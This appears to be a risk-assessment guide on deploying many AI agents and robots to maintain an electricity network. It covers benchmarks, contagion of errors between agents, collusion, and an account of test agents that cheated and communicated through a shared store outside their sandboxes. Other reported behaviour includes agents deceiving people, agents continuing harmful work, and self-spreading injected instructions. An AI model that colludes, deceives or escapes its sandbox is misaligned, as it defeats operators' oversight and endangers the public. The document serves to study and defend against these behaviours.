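Among 18 open models, F ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% and mostly increased with model size, while I stayed between 38% and 57%. The larger models completed more tasks safely because they completed more tasks overall. By the same approximation, the share of tasks completed dangerously is F × (1 − I). The smallest Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, had an F of 0.5% and an I of 41.4%, so it would complete about 0.3% of tasks dangerously. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, had an F of 52.5% and an I of 52.0%, so it would complete about 25% dangerously. A weak planner is relatively safe because its plans fail, so improving its planning makes it more dangerous unless its caution improves as well.

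These percentages don't apply to a substation. Zhang and colleagues chose the tasks because seven models had performed poorly on them, and they ran the models in November 2025. They also counted any danger as a failure, so oversalting a dish counts the same as leaving a knife near a child. On the other hand, their task descriptions were unusually tidy. When they added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to 50 of the tasks, safety fell by an average of 18.6 percentage points. GPT-5 mini still planned almost perfectly, but its safety score fell by 22.9 points. Maintenance agents will work with long equipment lists in which most entries are irrelevant, so the contractor should test its planner on real lists.

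A planner also has to refuse some commands. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), researchers from King's College London, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to rate 31 harmful tasks. The chatbots answered in writing, once for each version of the prompt, and no robot carried out the tasks. Microsoft's Copilot rated one harmful task acceptable, Google's Gemini three, ChatGPT eight and HuggingChat ten. All four rated taking away people's mobility aids as acceptable.

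The researchers judged a model unsafe if it failed even once, as an engineer might ground an aircraft after one critical part fails in a small test. That is reasonable when the failure is accepting a harmful task. It is less convincing when the failure is rating a harmful task as feasible, since a robot may be able to do it. The failure counts are weak evidence about today's models, but it is still useful to know that all four chatbots rejected "sexual predation", while two accepted a request to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. That request contains no alarming word, and neither does an instruction to open three isolators in the electricity network, even if it would black out a hospital. In King's College London's statement *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), the researchers warn against leaving a language model in sole control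 of a robot in safety-critical settings.

Models recognise danger much better in text than in video. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) used American hospital records to write scenarios that could end in injury. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. The best models correctly judged how a proposed action would affect the risk only 74% of the time. With video instead of text, accuracy at recognising risks fell by 40 percentage points for GPT-5 and 27 for Claude Opus 4.1.

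Jindal and colleagues at Google DeepMind also told the models about a robot's limits, such as a maximum load of 20 kg, and asked them to point out objects it could safely handle. The models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases, most often when the limit concerned what a gripper can hold. A robot that loses its grip halfway through turning a crank could leave an isolator partly open. The test used AI-generated pictures and videos, and the models are now a year old. Hansen and Xu say Gemini Robotics ER 2 is better than its predecessor and other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting people, but this is a developer's account of its own product.

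Newer studies observe what robots do, and the results are still poor. *LEASH* (Zhu et al., November 2026) gave six current models control of a robot arm in 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. In one task, a cat jumps into a laundry basket just as the robot is about to drop a dumbbell into it. In another, a note on the table tells the robot to put a power bank in water. In a third, the robot must remember that a pan is hot before handing it to someone. Harm rates ranged from 9.06% to 76.92% across the models, which included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

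These rates include potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, so they aren't injury rates. The highest rate matches ten in thirteen, so it probably comes from the physical tasks, where one task changes the rate by almost eight percentage points. Some models were also much more hesitant around people with the physical robot than in similar simulated scenes. The error in the simulations was on the safe side, but it shows that simulations can mislead assessors about how a robot will behave near a crew.

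Zhu and colleagues then added a safeguard. A separate, faster model scores the task, each proposed action and each operation that may be irreversible, and blocks anything that scores at or below a threshold. Harm fell for all six planners, and four caused none on the physical robot. A check immediately before a breaker moves would suit the contractor well. But the planner and the checking model use the same camera images and the same written safety policy, so the check isn't an independent barrier, and glare on a lens could mislead both. The same team designed both the test and the safeguard, so the contractor should repeat the comparison on its own equipment.

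Other tests find the same tension between skill and safety. In *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), which covers web, phone and robot tasks, the best of 13 agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks while keeping to every safety constraint, and strong performance often came with severe violations. Reaction time on real hardware remains poorly tested, and a review of benchmarks in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists end-to-end timing on robots as missing. This gap matters for claims that a robot stops when someone approaches. Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped in Google's tests, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Li and colleagues also document weaknesses that attackers can exploit at every link of the chain.

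### Robots and the human bottleneck

An agent without a robot needs a person's help to move anything that isn't connected to a network. That person may refuse, ask for an explanation or notice that something looks wrong. A robot removes the need to persuade anyone, so some people see robots as a turning point for catastrophic risk. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied AI* that owners of capable robots would depend less on workers, and they think this concentration of power could even help someone carry out a coup.

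People are a weaker barrier at present than the argument assumes. A maintenance crew doesn't have to be persuaded to open an isolator, because it acts on work orders. Agents can also deceive people, as GPT-6 Astra did when it invented identities in AISI's simulation. A crew can prevent only the harm it can see coming. It would notice a colleague on the line it was about to energise, but it wouldn't know that agents had taken a parallel line out of service 80 kilometres away. Replacing the crew with a robot therefore removes an important barrier to electrocution but almost none to the winter blackout, which the control room has to prevent.

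People also correct bad instructions without being asked, so a contractor that has only sent work orders to people may not know how many of those orders were wrong. According to *Gemini Robotics 2*, the software vendor eesel AI's reading of Google's charts, Gemini Robotics ER 2 scored 74% when it directed a person operating a robot remotely and 60% when it directed a vision-language-action model on a real robot. The vendor attributes the difference to the person, who recovers from a bad grasp and fills in what the instruction left out. The difference may also reflect the vision-language-action model's lack of skill.

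Robots are still a limited substitute for people. Parada acknowledges that Google's robots need to become faster and more precise, and describes tasks that last several minutes. Most adults would find it easy to tie knots or seal a plastic bag, the delicate tasks that Parada lists for the five-fingered hand. Zhu and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-6 Astra usually succeeded at placing a block in a bowl but did badly at fitting a puzzle piece. Software can start a thousand more agents in minutes, but each additional robot has to come from a factory and reach the site. It then needs electricity, spare parts and someone to free it when it gets stuck. A group of agents that tried to run an electricity network against its owner's will would soon run out of working robots.

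These limits protect much better against a long campaign than against a single harmful movement. Opening a breaker takes seconds and requires only one charged robot already beside it. The contractor's robots will be there because it bought them to work on this equipment. Breaker handles and cranks are also far easier to grip than a plastic bag, and the contractor can modify them to suit the robot.

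Local shut-off needs a separate check. A person beside a robot can press its emergency stop, but many substations have no staff on site. Disconnecting the network may not stop the robot either. One of Google's new models runs entirely on the robot so that it can operate without an internet connection, and such a robot might finish its last instruction after the control room loses contact with it. The contractor should therefore require the robots to stop when the connection fails, and test this with a robot partway through a switching operation, because stopping halfway may be dangerous too.

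The argument about the human bottleneck is thus strongest for a future with many robots that can maintain one another. Today it is a reason to pay particular attention to jobs where the person on site was the last check. Assessors can find these jobs by asking, for each manual task a robot takes over, what a competent worker would have noticed before touching the equipment.

### From an injured bystander to a catastrophe

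Perlo and colleagues sort the risks of embodied AI into four groups: physical, informational, economic and social. Physical risks include deliberate and accidental harm. Informational risks include surveillance by robots that carry cameras into private places, economic risks include lost jobs, and social risks include discrimination and unclear liability. Physical risks matter most for a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A wave of job losses could cost far more than $1 billion, but it wouldn't happen in one incident or count as damage to property.

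Most physical harm from robots falls far below that threshold. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries increased after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. Their examples include a robot that puts a full glass on a tilted table and a group of robots that run people over while trying to free themselves from a jam. Such harm is likely wherever robots work near people, but a robot arm can injure only people within its reach, so a catastrophe requires something that multiplies the harm.

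Weapons are one such multiplier. Perlo and colleagues reported in 2025 that lethal AI-controlled drones already existed, but that fully autonomous military robots were not yet widely used in combat. The contractor's robots carry no weapons, so the assessor can exclude this pathway as long as nobody changes the equipment.

A hazardous site can also multiply the harm a robot does, because the site supplies the energy or poison. Opening one valve in a chemical plant may release more gas than any robot could carry. Similarly, a small movement at a breaker can redirect a city's power supply. A single robot could therefore start a catastrophe if the grid already lacked spare capacity, though with enough spare capacity the same movement would have little effect beyond the substation.

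The remaining multiplier is the number of robots that fail together. If a fault made the robots energise lines with two people working on each, it would take 26 lines at once to exceed 50 casualties. Damage could reach the damage threshold if the fault made each of the 200 robots destroy equipment worth slightly more than $5 million, roughly the value of one large transformer. A shared fault could produce either outcome, though neither is plausible as a coincidence.

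Suppose each of 200 robots has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of a dangerous fault. That gives an average of 0.2 faults a day. Now suppose the robots never fail individually, but each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a faulty software update causes a dangerous fault in all 200 at once. The average is still 0.2 faults a day.

| | Isolated faults | One faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of faults per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
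| Days with at least one fault | about 66 a year | one in about 2.7 years |
| Days with three or more faults | one in about 2.4 years | one in about 2.7 years |
| Robots affected on such a day | nearly always three | 200 |

Isolated faults would cause injuries every year, and the contractor would learn from them. The faulty update would probably cause nothing in the first year, and then every robot would fail on the same day. The assessor can't tell from an average fault rate which of these situations applies. A later step in the assessment covers how to calculate the risk of such common-cause failures, but the contractor can reduce this risk before then. It can update five robots at quiet substations and wait before updating the rest, and it can limit how many robots may operate switchgear in the same hour. Something other than the robots' software has to enforce that limit, or the update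 could remove it.

Besides updates, the robots all share the equipment register, in which the agents can change any record. If an agent applied a wrong rule to the whole register, such as swapping the codes for "open" and "closed" on one model of isolator, 200 robots that were working properly could make the same mistake. A camera check at the isolator would help only if the robot stopped when the image didn't match the register.

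### What robot standards and machinery law check

Safety engineers have decades of experience with industrial robots, and much of it still applies. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, covers risk assessment, protective controls and stopping functions. ISO 13482 covers service robots and requires attention to unreliable sensors. Jindal and colleagues also drew on ISO/TS 15066, which gives guidance on limiting the force of robots that work beside people. Measures like these would reduce injuries from the contractor's robots, whichever model controlled them.

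The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 adds requirements for machines sold in the EU. Perlo and colleagues describe it as covering hazards ranging from unsuitable materials to people getting trapped inside a machine, with outside bodies testing compliance. The regulation mentions machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and different levels of autonomy, so its drafters had learning systems in mind. Such machines must not act outside their defined task and movement space.

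That rule assumes someone can define the dangerous actions in advance and that they look different from the permitted ones. A robot can energise a line with people on it while staying within its movement space, using the permitted force and performing a task from its official list. The movement is deadly because of the state of the line, which may be several kilometres long. Zhu and colleagues argue that traditional robot safety handles only hazards that engineers can specify beforehand as limits on the machine's state. For switchgear, engineers can specify the worst hazards beforehand, but the limits have to refer to voltages and earth connections as well as the position of an arm.

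Certification also assumes that a machine will behave the same way after the test as it did during it. That is a fair assumption for a conventional robot, since the same program produces the same movement. But a learned model may respond differently when the light changes, and an update can alter its behaviour without altering any visible part. Perlo and colleagues consider current robot rules ill-suited to highly autonomous systems that learn continuously, and they doubt that the laboratories that now test materials and locks could evaluate such systems. An operator could avoid part of the problem by freezing the software between certifications, but this would delay repairs to known faults.

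Some duties help with investigating accidents. Perlo and colleagues note that the Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, while the EU's AI Act requires at least six months for high-risk systems. A company can satisfy both by keeping its records for a year, although Perlo and colleagues call the two requirements contradictory. Their criticism of the requirement that it must be possible to correct a machine at all times is stronger, because the requirement doesn't specify who makes the correction or how. If the contractor meets it with a remote connection to every robot, a faulty update could also reach all 200 through that connection.

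Passing a benchmark doesn't close these gaps. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, argues that Google's latest safety benchmark tests a model under test conditions but can't establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The contractor needs evidence for each type of substation. The most valuable test would measure whether the interlock blocks the switch on a live or occupied line when the robot receives the worst possible command and pushes with full force.

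## Estimating how errors and harmful instructions spread between agents

The 10,000 agents read the same equipment register as the 200 robots, so one agent's wrong entry can mislead other agents and the robots. The misled agents may copy the error into crew bookings, emails and outage requests, where more agents will read it. To estimate how far an error will spread, the assessor needs to know how often agents read one another's work, how often they accept what they read, and how long an error goes uncorrected.

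### Routes from one agent to another

Messages are the most obvious route by which errors and harmful instructions spread, and the easiest to log. Shared memory and files are harder to watch, because one agent can leave a false entry that another reads a month later. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

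Agents can also copy skills, which are stored instructions or small programs for a particular job. If one agent writes a faulty skill for calculating spare capacity and 500 others load it, they will all make the same mistake without exchanging a message. Errors and harmful instructions most often spread through ordinary work, where one agent's output is another's input. For example, a demand forecast goes into an outage plan, which goes into a crew booking. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) treats this handover as the basic unit for studying risk in populations of agents, and lists the design choices that govern it, including which agents can address which, what each can see and how soon, what it remembers, and whether agents act in turn or all at once. The contractor controls all of these choices.

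Some routes between agents exist by accident. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents, many of which run separate tasks side by side. In one set-up for programming agents, the default settings put software environments that were meant to be separate on the same network, and the researchers passed three new pieces of text from one to the other. The researchers supplied the address, so the test showed that the route exists but not that an agent would find it. Another set-up blocked the same transfer by giving each environment its own network. The contractor should therefore use network settings and file permissions, as well as the planned workflow, to count contacts between agents.

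### Failures that spread without an attacker

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier report from the same Australian research group, the Gradient Institute. It covers systems in which one organisation controls every agent, and four of the six failure modes it describes help to explain how errors spread.

The simplest way for an error to spread between agents is a cascading reliability failure, in which later agents build on an early mistake. In an example from Reid and colleagues' 2026 report, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A second agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a third reorganises the factory and a fourth books the trucks. Each later agent does its own job correctly, but with the wrong number. A human colleague might have questioned the figure, but agents typically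 accept what they receive. The report also cites a study by Barrak of a team of a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

Agents can miscommunicate even when each one uses a word correctly by its own definition. Suppose a grid agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail but can't yet carry a full load. A public communications agent takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. Demand surges, and the substation fails again. A form with a separate field for the maximum safe load would prevent this if the receiving agent has to stop when the field is empty.

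Reid and colleagues use the term "monoculture collapse" for the blind spots shared by agents built on the same or similar models. In their example, five fraud-detection agents all miss the same new scheme, and their agreement makes the system more confident. The contractor would face this problem if it used one agent to check another's outage requests. Suppose each agent misses 1% of dangerous requests. If their errors were independent, both would miss one in 10,000 dangerous requests. If the checker missed half of what the first agent missed, both would miss one in 200.

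Buying a second model from another company may help less than expected. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement would arise by chance on questions with few possible answers, but the finding is still a reason to measure how often two models fail together.

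Conformity bias develops through discussion. One agent makes a confident mistake, others agree, and each new agreement puts more pressure on the rest. A vote among agents that have seen one another's answers is therefore weaker evidence than the same vote among agents that answered independently. Having each agent answer before it sees the others' answers reduces this effect, but it doesn't correct a blind spot that all of them had from the start.

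### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists summarise the spread of a disease with a reproduction number, the average number of people to whom one infected person passes it. For agents, it is the average number of further agents to which one affected agent passes an error or instruction:

R = c × p × D

Here c is the number of contacts per day, meaning how many other agents read something the affected agent has written. The chance that a contact leads the reader to repeat the error or act on it is p, and D is the number of days before someone corrects the affected agent.

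Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 10,000 maintenance agents has 20 contacts a day, the chance of transmission is 0.04 and correction takes two days. Then R = 20 × 0.04 × 2 = 1.6. The first agent passes the error to 1.6 others on average, and they pass it to 2.56. The tenth round of transmission adds about 110 agents. Growth slows once many of the agents have already had the error. If the population is well mixed, so that any agent is equally likely to contact any other, and corrected agents become immune, the share z that is eventually affected satisfies

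z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

For R = 1.6, the solution is about 0.64, or 6,400 agents. An error may die out early because the first few agents happen to pass it to nobody. In the simplest version of the model, this happens in 36% of outbreaks that begin with one agent. If errors arise often, though, a large outbreak is likely, since the chance that five separate outbreaks all die out early is only 0.6%.

Halving the chance of transmission to 0.02 gives R = 0.8. Each round is now smaller than the one before, and the average outbreak, including the first agent, is

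1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R) = 5 agents

Faster correction works just as well, as these invented cases show.

| Contacts per day | Chance of transmission | Days before correction | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04 | 2 | 1.6 | 64% of all agents, if the outbreak takes hold |
| 20 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.8 | 5 agents on average |
| 20 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.8 | 5 agents on average |
| 24 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.96 | 25 agents on average |
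| 20 | 0.04 | 4 | 3.2 | 95% of all agents, if the outbreak takes hold |

The fourth row differs from the second by only four contacts a day, but its outbreaks are five times as large. Small measurement errors therefore matter a great deal near R = 1. With 20 contacts a day and two days to correction, a transmission chance of 0.02 is safe and 0.025 is on the threshold. In 1,000 test exposures, an assessor would expect 20 transmissions at 0.02 and 25 at 0.025, and luck alone could easily account for that difference, so the contractor should aim for an R well below 1.

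### Experiments on the chance of transmission

Experiments with current models suggest that 0.04 may be too low. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) made the most controlled measurement in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*. They connected six copies of xAI's grok-4.3 in three patterns, planted a false claim with one copy and repeated this for 36 fictional tasks. The claim misled an average of 0.667 other agents when each agent had two neighbours, 1.333 with four and 1.667 with five. In every pattern, a third of the exposed agents accepted the claim, so extra links did harm simply by exposing more agents.

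That third reflects how the researchers designed the test. They gave each agent a reliability score for its own source and another for its neighbour's claim, and the model followed the scores in all 420 decisions. With five neighbours, every agent received the claim at once, but those that didn't accept it all had information at least as reliable. Even when the reproduction number is above 1, an error may not spread to every agent if some have good reason to reject it.

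Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's standing instructions. In five of the six widely used multi-agent software frameworks they tested, the error reached every agent, even in some teams with an agent assigned to review the work. Using an epidemic model fitted to their results, they estimated that the chance of an agent picking up the error from one neighbour in one round was between 0.37 and 0.92, depending on how the agents were connected. Agents dropped the error at a rate of at most 2.5% per round. But standing instructions carry unusual authority. In a separate test, a bare false claim inserted at the application level usually failed to reach the final output.

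Harmful behaviour, like false information, can spread between agents. Wu and colleagues began with the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board. They gave four model set-ups 20 tasks each. On normal tasks, the agents took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of cases. When they inherited another agent's half-finished harmful work with the instruction "Continue", they did so in 40% to 95% of cases. Asking directly for the same harmful action produced rates 5 to 45 percentage points lower, so a model that refuses a harmful request may still continue harmful work already in progress. With only 20 tasks, a single case changes a rate by 5 percentage points. The experiment covered only one handover, and the researchers don't claim to have shown an outbreak that started and spread by itself.

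An attacker can also write instructions designed to spread. An agent that stores such an instruction includes it in documents it writes later, and other agents pick it up from those documents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested this with simulated personal assistants that had private memories and no direct contact, but whose users exchanged documents. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the instruction reached 60% to 80% of the agents in larger simulations, through chains of up to eight handovers. An automated search had refined the text for each model, so these figures apply to a determined attack rather than accidental spread. The main version of the attack also required the assistants to contact an outside server, which the contractor could prevent by restricting outgoing traffic.

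If a third of contacts led to transmission in the maintenance system, R would be about 13. All these researchers chose what to plant, and many everyday errors would spread less easily. But the contractor can't assume a transmission chance as low as 0.04 without measuring it on its own agents. If the chance were one in three and correction took two days, R would exceed 1 once each agent had more than 1.5 contacts a day.

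Cutting contacts that far also makes it harder for agents to catch mistakes by comparing answers. Niu and colleagues calculate this trade-off for 32 agents that each have a 65% chance of being right and decide by majority vote. Each agent needs 16 neighbours to reach 90% accuracy. In one of their illustrative cases, errors start to multiply at 25 neighbours, which leaves a workable range of 16 to 24. If agents accept errors twice as readily, no workable range remains. The calculation assumes independent answers, so copies of one model would gain less from the extra links. Niu and colleagues also show that adding neighbours doesn't raise R in their model if each agent divides a fixed amount of communication among them. Capping each agent's total messages may therefore be better than capping the number of agents it can reach.

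### Where the simple model fails

The basic formula treats every agent as average, but some agents are hubs that many others depend on. Xie and colleagues planted errors in two frameworks where one agent coordinates the rest. An error planted with the coordinator reached every agent, while one planted with an ordinary worker reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

Even a few hubs can undo a safe average. Suppose 100 of the maintenance agents are coordinators that read from and write to 218 others a day, while the remaining 9,900 do so with 18. The average is still 20 contacts. But coordinators are both more likely to pick up an error and more likely to pass it on, so the right figure for c is the average of the squared contacts divided by the average number of contacts:

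c = 796 / 20 ≈ 40

With a transmission chance of 0.02, R is back at 1.6 in the system that seemed safe at R = 0.8. Checking messages at the coordinators would help most.

The 64% result also assumes that corrected agents are immune, but an agent corrected in the morning may read the same false record that afternoon. If correction gives no immunity, the share of agents with the error settles at 1 − 1/R in the simple model. For R = 1.6, about 3,750 agents would have the error at any one time until someone removed its source. The contractor should therefore correct the register before it corrects the agents.

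Errors and instructions can also change as they spread. Agents paraphrase what they pass on, which usually weakens an instruction but may occasionally produce a version that other agents accept more readily. An attacker can also see which instructions fail and revise them. A value of p measured in March may therefore be too low by June, even if the contractor has changed nothing.

Identical models cause the most serious problem for the formula, because p is an average over different errors. Suppose one false claim in 25 convinces every copy of a model and the other 24 convince none. The average chance is still 0.04 and the average R still 1.6, but 24 of the claims do not spread at all, while the remaining one has an R of 40 and reaches almost every agent. An assessor who planted ten false claims would have a 66% chance of including none that spread. Assessors should therefore test many different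 errors and report the worst results alongside the average.

### Flash crashes and power-grid cascades

In the US flash crash of May 6, 2010, share prices fell sharply within minutes and mostly recovered within the hour. Trading programs can amplify such a fall without sending each other messages. Each sells because the price has dropped, and its sale lowers the price that the others react to. The maintenance agents could amplify a shortage of crews in a similar way through the crew calendar. If crews look scarce, agents book them earlier than necessary, which makes crews look even scarcer.

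Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices move too far. Reid and colleagues recommend comparable limits for agents, such as a cap on how often one may act, though they acknowledge that the thresholds are hard to choose. A halt would suit the contractor, provided that no robot stops partway through switching, because most maintenance can wait a day. But it wouldn't remove the underlying error. Someone would still have to correct the false record, whereas a share price can recover once buyers return.

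In power-grid cascades, such as the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, each line that fails shifts its load onto the others, so further failures become more likely as the cascade grows. Failures among agents could spread in the same way through their workload. If the contractor suspends 1,000 affected agents and the other 9,000 take over their tasks, each has 11% more to do, and the people reviewing their work may fall behind. The contractor therefore also needs spare capacity among its agents and reviewers.

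The comparison with power grids is weaker for predicting how failures spread. Engineers can calculate in advance how current will redistribute after a line fails, because it follows known physical laws. No one has an equation that predicts which claims a language model will accept, and its behavior may change when it is updated. Protective equipment can also isolate a faulty line by measuring its current, but a false message between agents may look exactly like a true one.

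### From a spreading fault to a catastrophe

The danger from a shared error depends on how many affected agents have access to the same hazardous system. An error shared by 6,400 agents that can only write notes would be an expensive nuisance, while one shared by five agents with authority over parallel lines into the same city could cause a blackout. In the "stable" substation example, a single transmission was enough. The assessor therefore has to combine the reproduction number with the reach table.

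Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 agents can approve outages. An outbreak among five agents chosen at random has about a 5% chance of including at least one of the 100. In an outbreak of 6,400, about 64 of the 100 would have the error. If every agent can approve outages, even the smallest outbreak includes an agent that can approve them. The 5% figure is too low if the approving agents are also hubs, which is likely because the other agents send them requests.

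Speed matters as much as access, but R doesn't measure it. R is 1.6 both for 20 contacts a day with correction after two days and for 20 contacts an hour with correction after two hours. In a simple model where D is the average correction time, the number of affected agents initially grows exponentially at a rate of (R − 1)/D. Growing from one affected agent to 100 takes about 15 days in the slower case and about 15 hours in the faster one. In the faster case, an error that appears at five in the afternoon could affect 100 agents by eight the next morning, before the data manager arrives.

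A spreading fault becomes a catastrophe if the affected agents can act on a hazardous system before anyone stops them. The contractor can slow the harm as well as the spread. If people need two days to notice a shared error and one more to cancel the resulting outages, agents should have to approve every outage more than three days before switching starts. Robot commands cannot be delayed in this way, so the automatic limit on simultaneous switching must not rely on the equipment register.

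## Checking how agents behave as a group

Agents can cause harm as a group even if no error spreads between them. Two agents with accurate records may each try to send the last free crew to their own district, and a third may exaggerate a fault because its score depends on getting that crew. After estimating the reproduction number, the assessor still has to find out how the agents treat one another when their work overlaps.

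### Failed coordination and conflict

Hammond and colleagues describe three kinds of group failure: miscoordination between agents that share a goal, conflict between agents whose goals differ, and collusion between agents that should be competing, as in a market. Agents that are each loyal to their owner can still conflict, since the owners' interests may diverge.

The 10,000 maintenance agents all work for one contractor, but the way it scores them can still create conflict between them. Suppose the contractor scores each district's agents on their own backlog and sends crews wherever the agents report the most urgent faults. In each cell of this invented table, the first number is district A's score and the second is district B's.

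| | B reports honestly | B exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| A reports honestly | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A exaggerates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A scores one point more by exaggerating, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore exaggerate and score 2 instead of 3, and the crews no longer go where they are most needed on the network. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Agents can also fail when they prefer the same outcome, as in the game known as a Stag Hunt. Suppose two agents could repair neighbouring lines during one shared outage, which would give each a score of 4. An agent that waits for the shared date alone loses its crew and scores 1. An agent that goes ahead separately scores 3 if the other waits and 2 if it doesn't. Sharing is best for both, but an agent will go ahead separately if it doubts that its partner will wait. The two lines are then out of service one after the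 other, which takes longer than a shared outage.

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 written scenarios structured as games such as the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. Overall, the models chose the action with the best combined result 61% of the time. The average was 57% in Stag Hunts, 47% in Prisoner's Dilemmas, and only 80% even in pure coordination games, where the two sides just have to match. If two agents each independently chose the better action in a Stag Hunt 57% of the time, they would both choose it only 32% of the time.

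The models differed widely in Prisoner's Dilemmas, where Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. More capable models didn't reliably cooperate more. A Llama model with only 3 billion parameters scored 72% overall, compared with 63% for GPT-5.2 and 46% for Gemini 3 Pro. A contractor that upgrades its agents could therefore end up with agents that plan better but cooperate less.

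These figures come from single choices in written scenarios, without messages between the two sides, and GPT-5.1 both wrote and filtered the scenarios. Cooperation also isn't always safe, since a minister who limits weapons while the rival accelerates gets the worst result. This matters less among one contractor's agents, because the contractor wants them to cooperate and can change the rules of the game. In Cobben and colleagues' tests, changes to the rules improved outcomes by up to 31%, and mediation worked best. For the electricity network, the simplest change would be to score every agent on the whole region's spare capacity and backlog.

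Unclear roles also cause miscoordination. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 kinds of group failure in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. Their agents did well when task assignments were either very clear or so vague that the agents had to organise themselves. They did worst in between, where their attempts to adapt clashed with their assigned roles. A maintenance manual that covers most but not all situations would put the contractor's agents in that middle range.

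### Collusion

Collusion matters to an assessor because many safeguards rely on one agent to check another. For example, giving separate logins to the agent that proposes outages and the agent that approves them achieves little if the two cooperate to get outages through.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, tested whether agents on a cooperative team would favour one another if they could talk privately. The teams had joint tasks, such as routing patients through hospitals or sharing out software repairs. The researchers opened a private channel between two members without telling them to use it for anything improper. They then had a language model read the messages and score them for collusion from 0 to 5. They also calculated each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have gained by changing its own action while everyone else's stayed the same:

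coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair

The pair's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models compared with teams that had only a public channel. The judge's score rose by a point or more in only two models. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, each measure rose in 15 models.

Eleven out of 19 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any increase counted, however small. If the channel made no difference and each model was equally likely to show an increase or a decrease, 11 or more would show an increase about 32% of the time, and 15 or more about 1% of the time. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel. One of the private messages they reproduce shows ordinary cooperation, with an agent saying which task it is taking and suggesting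 that the two avoid duplicating work.

The disagreement between the two measures is more useful to an assessor. A reviewer who read only the messages could miss agents whose actions favoured each other, and could raise a false alarm about agents that planned in writing to collude but then acted normally. The contractor should also look at results, such as which districts keep getting crews ahead of more urgent cases. Position also mattered in the hospital task, where coalitions told to pursue their own aims achieved them more reliably if they included the agent that distributed supplies. The contractor's equivalents are the agents that assign crews and approve outages.

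Agents may not need a communication channel to collude. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, sellers drifted towards keeping prices high without any explicit means of agreeing on them. In another simulation, two agents that shared a queue for cheap computing time moved each other forward and left the rest waiting. Warnings and instructions to behave fairly often failed to stop the behaviour while the rules still rewarded it. The contractor would do better to have the crew calendar reject unfair bookings than to tell the agents to be fair.

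### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of agents at OpenAI showed what such groups can do outside simulations designed to study them. The fullest public account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent was instructed to exploit one particular flaw in a piece of software, and no other, and to retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs unintentionally can't be exploited this way. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a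 public model, with its hacking filters switched off for the test.

Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it apart from the others, but all of them installed software from the same internal store. Agents with impossible tasks searched the store for a way to cheat and noticed traces of other agents there. They then found that the permission to install software also let them leave text where other agents could read it.

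According to OpenAI, its agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May. On July 4, their activity overloaded the store and caused an outage. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store on July 6, which erased the messages, and approved restarting the tests the next day. By July 8, agents were communicating through the new copy.

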